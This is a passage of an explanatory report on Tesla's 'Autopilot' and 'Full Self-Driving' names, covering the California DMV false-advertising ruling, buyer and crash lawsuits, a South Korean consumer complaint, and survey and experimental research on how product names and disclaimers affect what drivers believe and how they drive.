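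Even within that case, the absence of complaints is weak evidence that Tesla's claims misled no one. A driver who wrongly believes that the car needs no attention has no reason to complain to the DMV, at least until something goes wrong. The legal test also depends on what a reasonable person would understand, and Cox considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims, including one by a polling expert whom Tesla hired. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, about a third of buyers in that poll were at least partly confused by the names.

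**The DMV had known about the names for years.** Tesla began using "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016. It argued that the DMV knew this and took no action, which gave "implicit approval" that Tesla relied on. The delay reflects badly on the DMV, which let Tesla sell cars under both names for years before opening an inquiry. But a regulator's silence doesn't change what customers understand a name to mean, and Tesla has not pointed to any occasion when the DMV told it that the names were acceptable.

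### The penalty

The DMV had asked for a suspension of at least 30 days and restitution for customers. Cox proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days. Tesla called that "draconian", but she saw no reason to think the company would stop misleading the public without the threat of suspension. She refused restitution because the DMV had not established a measurable loss and working out who was owed what would be impractical.

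The DMV kept Cox's findings but softened her penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and put the sales suspension on hold to give Tesla time to comply. DMV director Steve Gordon said he wanted to give Tesla "one more chance" and that the company was very important to the state (Mui and Nieves (2025), in *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*).

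Tesla registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, about 11% of its worldwide deliveries. At that rate, a 30-day suspension would have interrupted roughly 15,000 sales, though Tesla could have recovered some of them afterwards. Tesla had warned that a suspension would affect the 33,000 people it employs at its factory and stores in the state.

Reports said Tesla had either 60 or 90 days to comply, and both figures come from the order. The Deep Dive's *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now* explains that Tesla had 60 days to file a statement about its use of "Autopilot", and the DMV then had 15 days to respond. The suspension was on hold for 90 days, which left time for both steps. Counting from December 16, Tesla's statement was due on February 14, 2026, and the suspension could have started in mid-March.

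Tesla could satisfy the DMV in two ways. It could declare that it had stopped using the name "Autopilot" for features below Level 3, and detail what it had done and when. Or it could declare that it had changed the product so that "Autopilot" operated at Level 3, 4 or 5, and give the DMV enough information to check.

The second option would have let Tesla keep the name if it made the name accurate. But doing so would also have made the cars autonomous vehicles under California law, subject to all the duties of that class. The DMV therefore made Tesla's use of this one name depend on how its cars were classified.

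### What Tesla changed

Tesla chose the first option. In January 2026, it ended Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) describes the change as a rebranding of the feature as "Traffic Aware Cruise Control". The new name is much less likely to mislead, since most drivers know cruise control and few would think it lets them stop watching the road.

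On February 14, the day its statement was due, Tesla also stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month. The DMV had not asked for a subscription model. Electrek suspects that the DMV's order gave Tesla a convenient opportunity to do something it already wanted to do, because owners who lose Autopilot have a reason to subscribe. Monthly payments do reduce one of the problems in the case, since subscribers pay for what the software does now rather than what it might do in several years.

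On February 17, the DMV announced that Tesla had complied and would keep both licenses (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)), and Tesla's sales were never interrupted.

Cox called "Full Self-Driving Capability" false and "Autopilot" merely ambiguous, yet Tesla had to give up "Autopilot" and kept most of the other name, mostly because of timing. While the case was pending, Tesla replaced "Capability" with "(Supervised)", and Gordon said that the DMV narrowed its demands to "Autopilot" because of changes Tesla had made to Full Self-Driving. Tesla hadn't made a similar change to "Autopilot", and the order did not give it the option of adding a qualifier.

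### Whether "(Supervised)" is enough

The DMV accepted the new name because, in its view, the added word makes clear that a driver must supervise. Cox was less definite, noting the change but writing that it would not burden Tesla to alter its marketing further to clarify that the cars do not drive themselves. The charges concerned the older name, so neither side had to prove how buyers understand the current one.

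The main argument for the qualifier is that buyers see it with the name before they pay. The phrase also arguably describes the product fairly, since the car drives for most of the trip while a person supervises.

In 2022, however, the DMV argued that a disclaimer is misleading if it contradicts the product's name. The disclaimer it rejected had the same meaning as "(Supervised)". If "full" means that the car needs no supervision, the new name contradicts itself, and putting the disclaimer in the name does not fix that. KFI also reported that Tesla used the qualifier inconsistently before 2026. People are likely to leave it out in conversation.

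The word "supervised" is also vague about how constantly the driver must pay attention, which is what matters most for safety. A manager may supervise an employee by checking in twice a day, and a teacher can mark papers while supervising an exam. Neither kind of supervision is enough at Level 2. A buyer could read the name carefully, understand that a person has to be in charge, and still think it is fine to look at a phone for a few seconds on an empty highway.

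Adding "(Supervised)" therefore probably corrects the belief that the car needs no driver, but it may do little to change how much attention drivers think they must pay. The net impression also depends on everything else Tesla tells customers. The DMV's condition for lifting the suspension concerned the name "Autopilot", so Tesla could meet it without changing Musk's forecasts or the name of its Robotaxi app. Customers who have heard those may give "Supervised" less weight.

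### Tesla's suit against the DMV

In a petition dated February 13, 2026, Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled the company a false advertiser (Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla had already complied with the order, which protected its sales, but it needed to sue to preserve its right to challenge the findings. Reuters had reported February 14 as the deadline for seeking court review, so Tesla could not wait to see whether the DMV would accept its changes. Some coverage nonetheless treated the petition as an about-face.

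In its petition, Tesla repeated its arguments about warnings and the DMV's long silence, and challenged the evidence more directly. It pointed out that no consumer testified to being misled and that the DMV offered no evidence that the systems were unsafe. It also argued that the DMV's only expert "was not a marketing expert or linguist" and so had no reliable basis for judging how a reasonable consumer would read the advertising (Gear Crushers' *Tesla appeals California Autopilot ruling on First Amendment grounds*). Tesla also objected that it could not find out what Cox had recommended while the DMV was considering her proposal.

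Tesla's most promising point is its criticism of the DMV's expert. Expertise in vehicle automation helps establish what a Level 2 system can do, which Tesla did not dispute, but not what customers think "Autopilot" means. The DMV could have commissioned its own consumer research or called owners as witnesses. Still, Cox had survey evidence, some of it from Tesla's own expert, and could read the website herself. She did not need a specialist to see that "no action required" conflicts with a duty to supervise. The safety evidence is less relevant, because an advertisement can mislead buyers even if the car is safe.

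In a reply with the same date, Tesla opposed a Public Utilities Commission rule on words like "robotaxi". It pointed to the "comprehensive enforcement mechanisms" already in place, including section 11713 of the Vehicle Code, but did not mention that the DMV had just used that section against Tesla.

Tesla argued in 2023 that the state's advertising rules for autonomous vehicles were unconstitutional. If a court agreed, those rules could hardly protect consumers in the way Tesla described to the Commission. Tesla's positions would have been consistent if it had argued only that the agency used its power wrongly in this case.

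The DMV has said it will defend the decision. The Superior Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so the findings still stand. Although the suspension can no longer hurt Tesla, people suing the company can quote the findings against it. In June 2026, a Tesla owner in Kentucky quoted them in a proposed class action over Full Self-Driving (Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026)).

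## Lawsuits by buyers and crash victims

California's DMV won its case without calling any customer who had believed Tesla's advertising. People who sue Tesla for money, however, have to connect the advertising to their own loss. A buyer must normally show exposure (they saw or heard the statement), reliance (it influenced their decision to pay), and a loss that a court can measure. A crash victim has an obvious loss, but causation is harder to prove because the victim may never have seen the advertising, and any effect it had on the crash came through the driver.

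A buyer with a receipt and a clear memory may be able to prove their case, but few people would hire a lawyer over software that cost a few thousand dollars. Buyers therefore try to sue as a class. In federal court, a class can claim damages only if the questions its members share outweigh those that differ from person to person, and what each buyer read before paying can easily differ.

### LoSavio v. Tesla and the hardware claim

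In early 2017, Thomas LoSavio bought two software packages for a new Tesla Model S. He paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, which included features such as automatic parking, and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving. He and other owners sued Tesla in September 2022. *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes two statements that LoSavio says misled him.

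The first was that every new Tesla had the hardware for Level 5. Musk announced this in October 2016, and Tesla kept a similar claim on its Autopilot web page from that month until August 2024. The second was Musk's forecast that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch".

Tesla does not dispute that it has yet to deliver the cross-country drive. Musk has told investors that Tesla will have to replace the computers of customers who bought Full Self-Driving with the older Hardware 3 system. His statement is strong evidence that Hardware 3 was inadequate, but it doesn't establish what Tesla knew in 2016.

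Tesla's arbitration agreement kept many owners from joining a class action. In 2023, a judge ruled that owners had to take their claims to individual arbitration, according to The Star's *Tesla scores Autopilot victory as judge rules owners must use arbitration* (2023). Judge Rita Lin therefore limited the two damages classes she certified on August 18, 2025, to Californians who had paid for Full Self-Driving before the agreement began to apply in May 2017 or who had later opted out of it. She also certified a third class to seek an order against Tesla's hardware claim.

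Tesla mainly objected that the owners could not show who had seen the claim. Courts usually accept that a whole class saw a statement if it was on the product's label or in an advertising campaign so large that almost nobody could have missed it. Tesla had bought no television or magazine advertisements. Lin thought this helped the owners, because it left Tesla's website as the main source of information. The Autopilot page was typically the only detailed written description of the features, and she inferred that almost anyone about to spend thousands of dollars on them would have read it.

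Tesla answered that in December 2019, only about 14,000 of the more than 11 million visitors to its website opened the Autopilot page. Lin gave this little weight because most visitors were not shopping for Full Self-Driving. The traffic figures also had gaps and left out the Model S and Model X pages, where Tesla had at times published the same claim.

She was right that the ratio is weak evidence about buyers. But the owners could have surveyed buyers about what they had read, and their marketing expert had not yet done a consumer survey.

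Lin reached the opposite conclusion about the cross-country forecast. Musk had made it four times, and the owners had no evidence that it ever appeared on Tesla's website. His 2017 post about it drew about 300 engagements and his 2019 post about 2,000. More than 200 million people follow his account, but that did not show that nearly every buyer had seen the forecast. A chief executive's predictions can therefore be harder to challenge in a class action than a statement on a product page.

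### Disclaimers, permits and the value of the software

Once a class has shown exposure to a statement, California law lets a court infer reliance if the statement would have mattered to a reasonable buyer. Lin found that the hardware claim met this test for people who bought Full Self-Driving. She excluded those who bought only Enhanced Autopilot, since Tesla had not marketed that package as full self-driving.

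Tesla argued that its disclaimers had corrected any false belief. It had stated on its website that self-driving features depended on "validation and regulatory approval", and in its manuals that the technology assisted the driver. Lin found that neither statement contradicted the hardware claim. A buyer could believe that the car had everything it needed and that Tesla was only waiting for permission. The manuals described what the car could do at the time, while the hardware claim was about what it would be able to do later.

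Tesla's warnings were a better defense against investors. In December 2025, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Tesla in a suit over its statements about Autopilot and safety, partly because the company had said the technology needed a "fully attentive driver" (Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025)). The judges took Musk to mean that a driver was safer with the technology than without it. The warning and the disputed statements were both about how the existing system worked with a driver.

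The owners also showed that Tesla had never applied to California regulators to deploy a Level 3 or higher vehicle. Lin thought this supported their argument that none of the cars could fully drive themselves. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company can have other reasons not to apply.

Tesla's failure to apply for regulatory approval may help the owners more in showing that they sued in time. LoSavio bought his Tesla in 2017 and says he discovered the problem in 2022. Tesla argues that he sued too late. The owners can reply that Tesla's talk of regulatory approval led them to blame regulators for the delay, when Tesla had never submitted the features for approval. Lin held that a court could decide this question for the whole class.

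The parties also disagree about how to measure the loss. California courts generally award the difference between what a customer paid and what the product was worth. The owners say the software was worth nothing because it had no safe and reliable self-driving features, so they want a full refund. That seems hard to prove for people who used features such as automatic parking for years. The district court noted that customers in FTC cases can get a full refund if they would not have bought the product without the false claim. Lin did not have to choose between the two measures because either could apply to the class as a whole.

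### The Ninth Circuit's reversal

Tesla obtained permission to appeal before trial, and Lin paused the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *Tesla 'Self-Driving' Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal*, 2026). On October 16, Ninth Circuit judges Ronald Gould, Jay Bybee and Daniel Bress reversed the certification of all three classes because they found too many individual questions about what buyers had seen before they paid (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). Buyers could complete a purchase without opening the Autopilot page, so the owners could not show that every class member had seen the hardware claim (Ehsan, *Tesla Just Won in Court*, 2026). Lin had acknowledged that buyers could skip the page but thought they would have read it anyway.

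The Ninth Circuit did not rule on whether the hardware claim was true, and the case goes back to Lin with the merits undecided. Tesla denies the allegations.

The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind courts in other cases. The owners' lawyers said the judges "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances here", and have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify when buyers can bring a deceptive-advertising claim as a class (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*). Appeals courts grant few such requests, and this one appears to be pending.

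Lin's view fits better with how people shop for expensive products. The Ninth Circuit's view would also let a company make a class action harder by putting a claim one click away from the checkout page instead of on it. But the owners had the burden of proof, and they asked the courts to infer something they could have tried to measure.

Every buyer of Full Self-Driving saw its name, but the name was not part of the class claims because a 2024 ruling had limited the suit to the hardware claim and the cross-country forecast. Ehsan expects claims about material that every buyer saw to have a better chance, but even those claims may fail. Two months before the Tesla ruling, the panel in *Rusoff v. The Happy Group, Inc* (Bress, 2026) reversed class certification in a suit over the words "free range" and "pasture raised" on egg cartons. The buyers could not show deception across the class, even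 though the words were printed on the product.

A class action over the name "Full Self-Driving" could fail if Tesla persuades the court that most of the class was not deceived. Tesla could cite its own expert's poll from the DMV case, which found that the company's product names at least partly confused about a third of buyers. A regulator, however, can reasonably act when an advertisement confuses a third of buyers.

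The owners can still sue individually or try to certify a smaller class of people who can show they saw the hardware claim. Either option would put less money at stake for Tesla.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a crash case, had not bought anything from the company. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. He went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides died, and Angulo survived.

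Her estate and Angulo sued under Florida's product liability law, which covers injuries caused by a defective product or an inadequate warning. They did not have to show that they had seen or relied on an advertisement. Urick, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*, a brief for business groups that support Tesla, list three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

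- Software that would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot in the area where the crash happened.
- A camera to check that the driver was paying attention.
- Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Marketing can matter even in a case about design, because one of Florida's tests for a defect is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and a company's own claims help create those expectations. In closing arguments, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told jurors that Tesla's choice of the name "Autopilot" showed it was willing to mislead people (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*). Jurors also heard Musk's public claims about the system. Tesla later argued that this evidence was unfair, but Judge Beth Bloom rejected the argument, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical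 $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned most of the blame to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These amounts are Tesla's share, so the jury must have valued the total losses at about $129 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which do not depend on a defendant's percentage of fault, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

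The split reduced Tesla's compensatory damages by about two-thirds, which shows how much a manufacturer gains by arguing that the driver had agreed to watch the road. The jury still held Tesla partly liable and awarded far more in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The best argument from Tesla's supporters is about causation. Urick and colleagues write that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver-assistance features, and that the plaintiffs had identified no car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash. Under Florida law, courts judge a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product. Urick and colleagues also argue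 that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could have made cars brake for no reason and risk being hit from behind.

If that is right, a more modest name might have made no difference once McGee reached down. The plaintiffs can answer that a driver who trusts the car too much is more likely to reach for a phone. Experiments on how names affect drivers can support that as a general tendency, but not establish what McGee believed that night.

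The business groups also say that Tesla had no duty to warn about an obvious danger, since drivers knew they had to keep watching the road. This is less convincing, because people know that distracted driving is dangerous but may not know how much of the danger a system called Autopilot removes. In the DMV's case, Judge Cox later found that the name could mislead a reasonable person on this point, although she was applying California's advertising law to later statements.

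The punitive award may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Urick and colleagues argue that Florida does not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product met industry standards, and that an award of nearly five times the compensatory damages is excessive in any case. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory amount (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Under that limit, Tesla would owe about $128 million in punitive damages and $170 million in all.

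The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

### South Korean buyers and software they could not legally use

In South Korea, the dispute is about whether customers were allowed to use the software at all. A consumer group, Citizens United for Consumer Sovereignty, prepared a complaint that it planned to file with the Korea Fair Trade Commission on November 5, 2026. Tesla had often charged buyers a one-time fee of 9.043 million won, about $6,700, for FSD (Supervised), according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Misled South Korean Customers About Automated-Driving Tech, Consumer Group Alleges* (2026).

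Only about 20% of the Teslas registered in South Korea can legally use the software. Those cars were built in the United States, and South Korea accepts American safety standards for them under a trade agreement. South Korea has no such agreement for cars built in China, which now make up most of Tesla's sales in the country. In 2025, 99% of the new Teslas sold there could not legally use the software. It is unclear how many of their owners had paid for it.

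The group says Tesla knew about this limit and kept selling to everyone. It objects to a "coming soon" promotion and a demonstration video filmed in South Korea, saying neither made clear that most new cars were ineligible. It wants the commission to stop Tesla from marketing the software for those cars, fine the company and refer the case to state investigators.

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment on the complaint. It has sent written answers to the commission, which had opened an investigation into Tesla's advertising earlier in the year. On October 8, the head of Tesla Korea, Seo Young-deuk, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had not formally asked the transport ministry to test the software. Tesla applied for certification two weeks later, after more than three years of sales. The ministry says the software breaks local safety rules, including one that requires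 drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

A claim about whether a feature is legally available is usually easier to check than one about what a car can do. LoSavio's lawyers need engineers to explain whether a car's cameras and computers could ever support full self-driving. In South Korea, the commission can look up where Tesla built a car and whether the rules allowed the software on it, regardless of how well the software drives. The answer is the same for every owner of a Chinese-built car. The loss is also simpler to assess, because a feature that an owner isn't allowed to switch on has little present value.

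The promise of future availability is harder to judge because "coming soon" is a forecast. Tesla could argue that buyers knowingly paid early for something that regulators would later approve, but that defense would be stronger if Tesla had applied for approval before taking their money. The California owners make a similar point about the references to "regulatory approval" on Tesla's website. In both countries, customers could have blamed regulators for a delay when Tesla had not applied for the approval it needed.

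The consumer group went to a regulator rather than a court, so it may not have to prove what each buyer saw. Claims Journal reported in late October that a South Korean court had already rejected a suit by owners seeking refunds for Full Self-Driving.

### Refunds, damages and changes to the advertising

Damages make misleading marketing more expensive, but they do not require a company to change it. The Benavides award did not require Tesla to stop using the name "Autopilot". Tesla dropped the name in the United States and Canada only after the DMV had threatened to suspend its sales. A settlement can leave the public record uncorrected, since it usually ends a case before a court decides whether the marketing misled anyone. Fortune reported that Tesla has settled some similar crash cases and that courts have dismissed others.

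Lawsuits are also slow. Tesla first published the hardware claim in 2016 and removed it from the Autopilot page in 2024, but no court has yet decided whether it was true. Most people who bought Full Self-Driving because of the claim would have paid years ago.

The owners in LoSavio asked for an injunction that would restrict the advertising directly, by barring Tesla from saying that its cars have the hardware for full self-driving until the cars can fully drive themselves. Tesla pointed out that the owners had not shown it was still making the claim. Lin let the request proceed because Tesla had not shown that it and Musk would refrain from repeating the statement.

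The Ninth Circuit's ruling removed the class seeking this order. LoSavio can probably still ask for it himself, since Lin found that he had standing to do so. If he won, other customers would benefit too, because Tesla could hardly remove the claim from its website for him alone. But the order would cover only the hardware claim, so Tesla could keep using the name "Full Self-Driving".

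## What names and disclaimers do to users

The name of a driver-assistance system can contribute to a crash only if it gives someone a false belief about the car that changes how they drive. Sellers say their warnings correct any false belief before it does harm. Researchers have tested each of these claims, though rarely in the same study, and have learned more about people's beliefs than about their driving. Surveys can also detect confusion that customers never report, which matters because Tesla's defense in California relied partly on the absence of complaints.

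### What people think the names mean

In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, commissioned a telephone survey about five Level 2 systems. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) analyzes the answers of 2,005 drivers. Each driver answered questions about two of the systems, chosen at random, and heard only their names.

Forty-eight percent of the drivers who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Knowledge gap* (2019). No more than 33% thought so for any other name. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

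Random assignment makes this good evidence that a name alone can change what people believe. But the effect may not come from the word's ordinary meaning. Although the interviewers did not mention Tesla, many drivers probably recognized its brand and remembered what they had heard about it.

The differences also depended on the activity. In IIHS's 2022 slides, *Driving automation research program*, 37% of drivers thought it safe to keep a foot away from the pedals with either Autopilot or Cadillac's Super Cruise, compared with 25% to 30% for the other names. Super Cruise was the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving, but at most a third of drivers thought they could safely let go of the wheel. A name can therefore make people too cautious as well as too trusting.

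A survey by AAA, the American motoring organization, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves (CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Shows 4 In 10 People Misjudge Driving Systems' Ability* (2018)). That figure combines several names, so it cannot show which of them caused the confusion.

Few drivers had used a Level 2 system when they answered these surveys. Mukherjee and colleagues put cars with such systems at 2.9% of new US sales in 2019 and about 46.5% by mid-2022, though they also cite higher estimates. A newer British survey suggests that people are still confused. The polling company Ipsos asked 2,186 adults in March 2025 how much attention a driver must pay with various systems switched on, and published the results in *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026), a report for the UK's Department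 for Transport. The correct answer for the five products below was full attention.

| Name | No attention | Some attention | Full attention | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| BlueCruise (Ford) | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% |

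Tesla's names misled many more people than the two "Cruise" names, partly because more people said they didn't know about the "Cruise" names. Among those who gave an answer, Tesla's names still did worse, but by a smaller margin. About 57% were wrong about Full Self-Driving, and just under half were wrong about SuperCruise and BlueCruise.

With Full Self-Driving on, 45% of the sample knew that the driver has full legal responsibility, but only 33% knew that the driver must pay full attention. At least 12% of the sample therefore knew about the responsibility but not about the need to pay full attention. Customers whose terms of service make them responsible for every trip may still not know that they have to watch the road.

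The public also uses "self-driving" more loosely than specialists do. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that the term correctly describes only a system whose user does not need to pay attention. In the British survey, 11% shared that understanding of "a self-driving car". Another 46% thought the person must be ready to take over in some situations, and 31% thought full attention was necessary. A court that asks what a reasonable customer understands would give the survey more weight than the specialists' definition. Even so, most respondents thought a self-driving car needs less than full attention, and a Level 2 driver who acted on that belief would be in danger.

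### Whether the belief changes how people drive

The most useful experiment on this point is Singer and Jenness (2020), *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*. The researchers recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car before. Everyone drove the same 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise on a highway, and the researchers covered the car's logos. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that AAA established, paid for the work.

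Half the drivers learned that the system was called "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned that it was called "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third saw a demonstration on the road.

Both versions contained the same safety information and nothing false, but they presented it differently. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head and later used both hands to open a water bottle. The narrator sounded energetic until he reached the system's limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice.

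Before the drive, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said they had to pay attention to the road and be ready to take over at all times. But the AutonoDrive group thought the car could do more. The researchers described 18 situations that tested steering and speed control, and this group was significantly more confident that the system could handle seven of them. They were more confident about all eight situations that involved a possible collision, most of which the system probably could not have handled. They were also more willing to eat, drive faster than usual or hold a phone conversation while using the system.

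Each participant then drove about 31 miles with a researcher in the passenger seat. The AutonoDrive group kept both hands away from the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group, and kept their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54%. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so these figures show greater trust, not necessarily misuse.

The evidence on reaction times is weaker. Near the end of the eastbound stretch, the system handed control back without advance notice. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% in the DriveAssist group. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's (2020) fact sheet on the study presents this as a finding. But in the full report, Singer and Jenness used a four-second cutoff chosen in advance and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The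 researcher in the car also often told slow drivers to take the wheel, so the longest times are unreliable.

Singer and Jenness changed the name, the emphasis, the pictures and the tone together, so their results cannot show how much the name contributed. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to ban a particular word, but it matters less in a deceptive-advertising case, which depends on the net impression.

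Skepticism may also fail to protect customers. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, but the group as a whole still overestimated the system more than the DriveAssist group did. Because the comparison is between groups, the skeptics themselves may have had accurate beliefs.

A German simulator study from 2018, which Singer and Jenness summarize, came closer to measuring harm. Drivers who had read an introduction designed to increase their trust looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly in an emergency and crashed more often. But the simulated car had Level 3 automation, which allows drivers to look away.

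### How owners say they treat their cars

In 2022, IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, about 200 for each system. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users (IIHS, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022).

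The order differs from the one in the telephone survey, where Autopilot inspired the most confidence about letting go of the wheel. One likely reason is that owners had learned what each system lets them do. Super Cruise users could take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while the other two required hands on the wheel almost all the time. Cadillac had also run television commercials in which drivers clapped along to a song. ProPILOT Assist had by far the lowest figure despite having "pilot" in its name, so that word cannot explain much of the difference, though the word "Assist" might.

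The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Men were a majority of both groups but only about half of ProPILOT owners. People who like to hand over the driving may choose a car that lets them do so.

Self-reports add more uncertainty. An owner could be comfortable treating a car as self-driving and still watch the road. Some owners may have meant only that they took their hands off the wheel, as Cadillac allows. Others may have hidden habits they knew were dangerous. Because IIHS chose frequent users, the percentages also do not describe all owners of these cars.

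### An experiment with a fake AI mouse

Outside cars, researchers have tested whether a false claim about AI changes how well people perform. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and asked them to click on targets. "AI washing" means exaggerating the AI in a product. Each student worked under three conditions, in varying order:

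- With a mouse described as ordinary.
- With a mouse that supposedly used predictive AI to correct the student's movements.
- With a mouse that supposedly adjusted to the student's heart rate and sweat, which a fake sensor appeared to measure.

The mouse worked the same way each time. The researchers scored the clicks with Fitts's law, a standard model of pointing in which difficulty (ID) rises with the distance to the target (D) and falls with its width (W): ID = log₂(2D/W). Dividing difficulty by movement time gives throughput, which measures speed and accuracy together in bits per second.

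| | Ordinary | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Error rate | 9.00% | 8.21% | 8.97% |

The description had a large effect on expectations (η² = 0.46) and almost none on throughput (η² = 0.01). η² measures how much of the variation the description accounts for. Ratings of workload and usability did not differ reliably either. With 28 participants, the study could detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

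This result is mildly reassuring about computer mice but is weak evidence about supervising an AI agent. The students made every movement themselves, so they could not hand any work to the imaginary AI. The danger with an agent is that a person who expects good work will not check it. A student also sees at once whether a click has missed, while an agent's mistake may stay hidden until someone looks for it.

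Von Felten and colleagues describe a closer comparison, a study by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people perceived it but not how far they followed its advice. To test directly whether an agent's description affects how many of its errors people miss, researchers could give people work containing known errors and vary how they describe the agent. The same test would be useful for any of the proposed labels for agents.

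The interviews after the mouse experiment are also relevant to supervision, because students still believed in a nonexistent AI feature after using the product. Even after 225 clicks with each fake system, many said the AI had made the cursor smoother or faster, and none suspected a deception.

### Whether owners learn the limits by use

Tesla rejected the 2018 telephone survey as "not representative of the perceptions of Tesla owners" or of people with experience of Autopilot, Digital Trends reported. The car site InsideEVs similarly argued in *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* that a system's abilities and limitations become clear once a person begins to use it.

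Tesla was right about whom the survey covered. The objection is also plausible, because people learn from mistakes they can see. Singer and Jenness describe a 2013 study in which 51 people read about adaptive cruise control and then used it on three simulated trips. One group read an accurate description, another read a description that left out possible problems, and a third read a description that added problems the system did not have. The participants' beliefs became more accurate as they used the system, and the group that had not been told about the problems trusted it least by the end.

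In Singer and Jenness's own experiment, using the system had the opposite effect. Before the drive, the two groups differed on all eight collision questions. Afterward they differed on only three, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident while the AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

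This is probably because participants drove for only half an hour on a quiet highway and rarely met a situation that tested their assumptions. A longer study from 2015 is consistent with this explanation. Fifteen people used adaptive cruise control on ten drives over two months, and they tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never encountered.

The British survey is weaker evidence against the objection. Among people who had driven with at least one assistance feature, 52% were wrong about the attention Full Self-Driving requires, compared with 38% of those who had not. But the features included simple ones such as parking assistance, and people without experience may have been more likely to answer "don't know".

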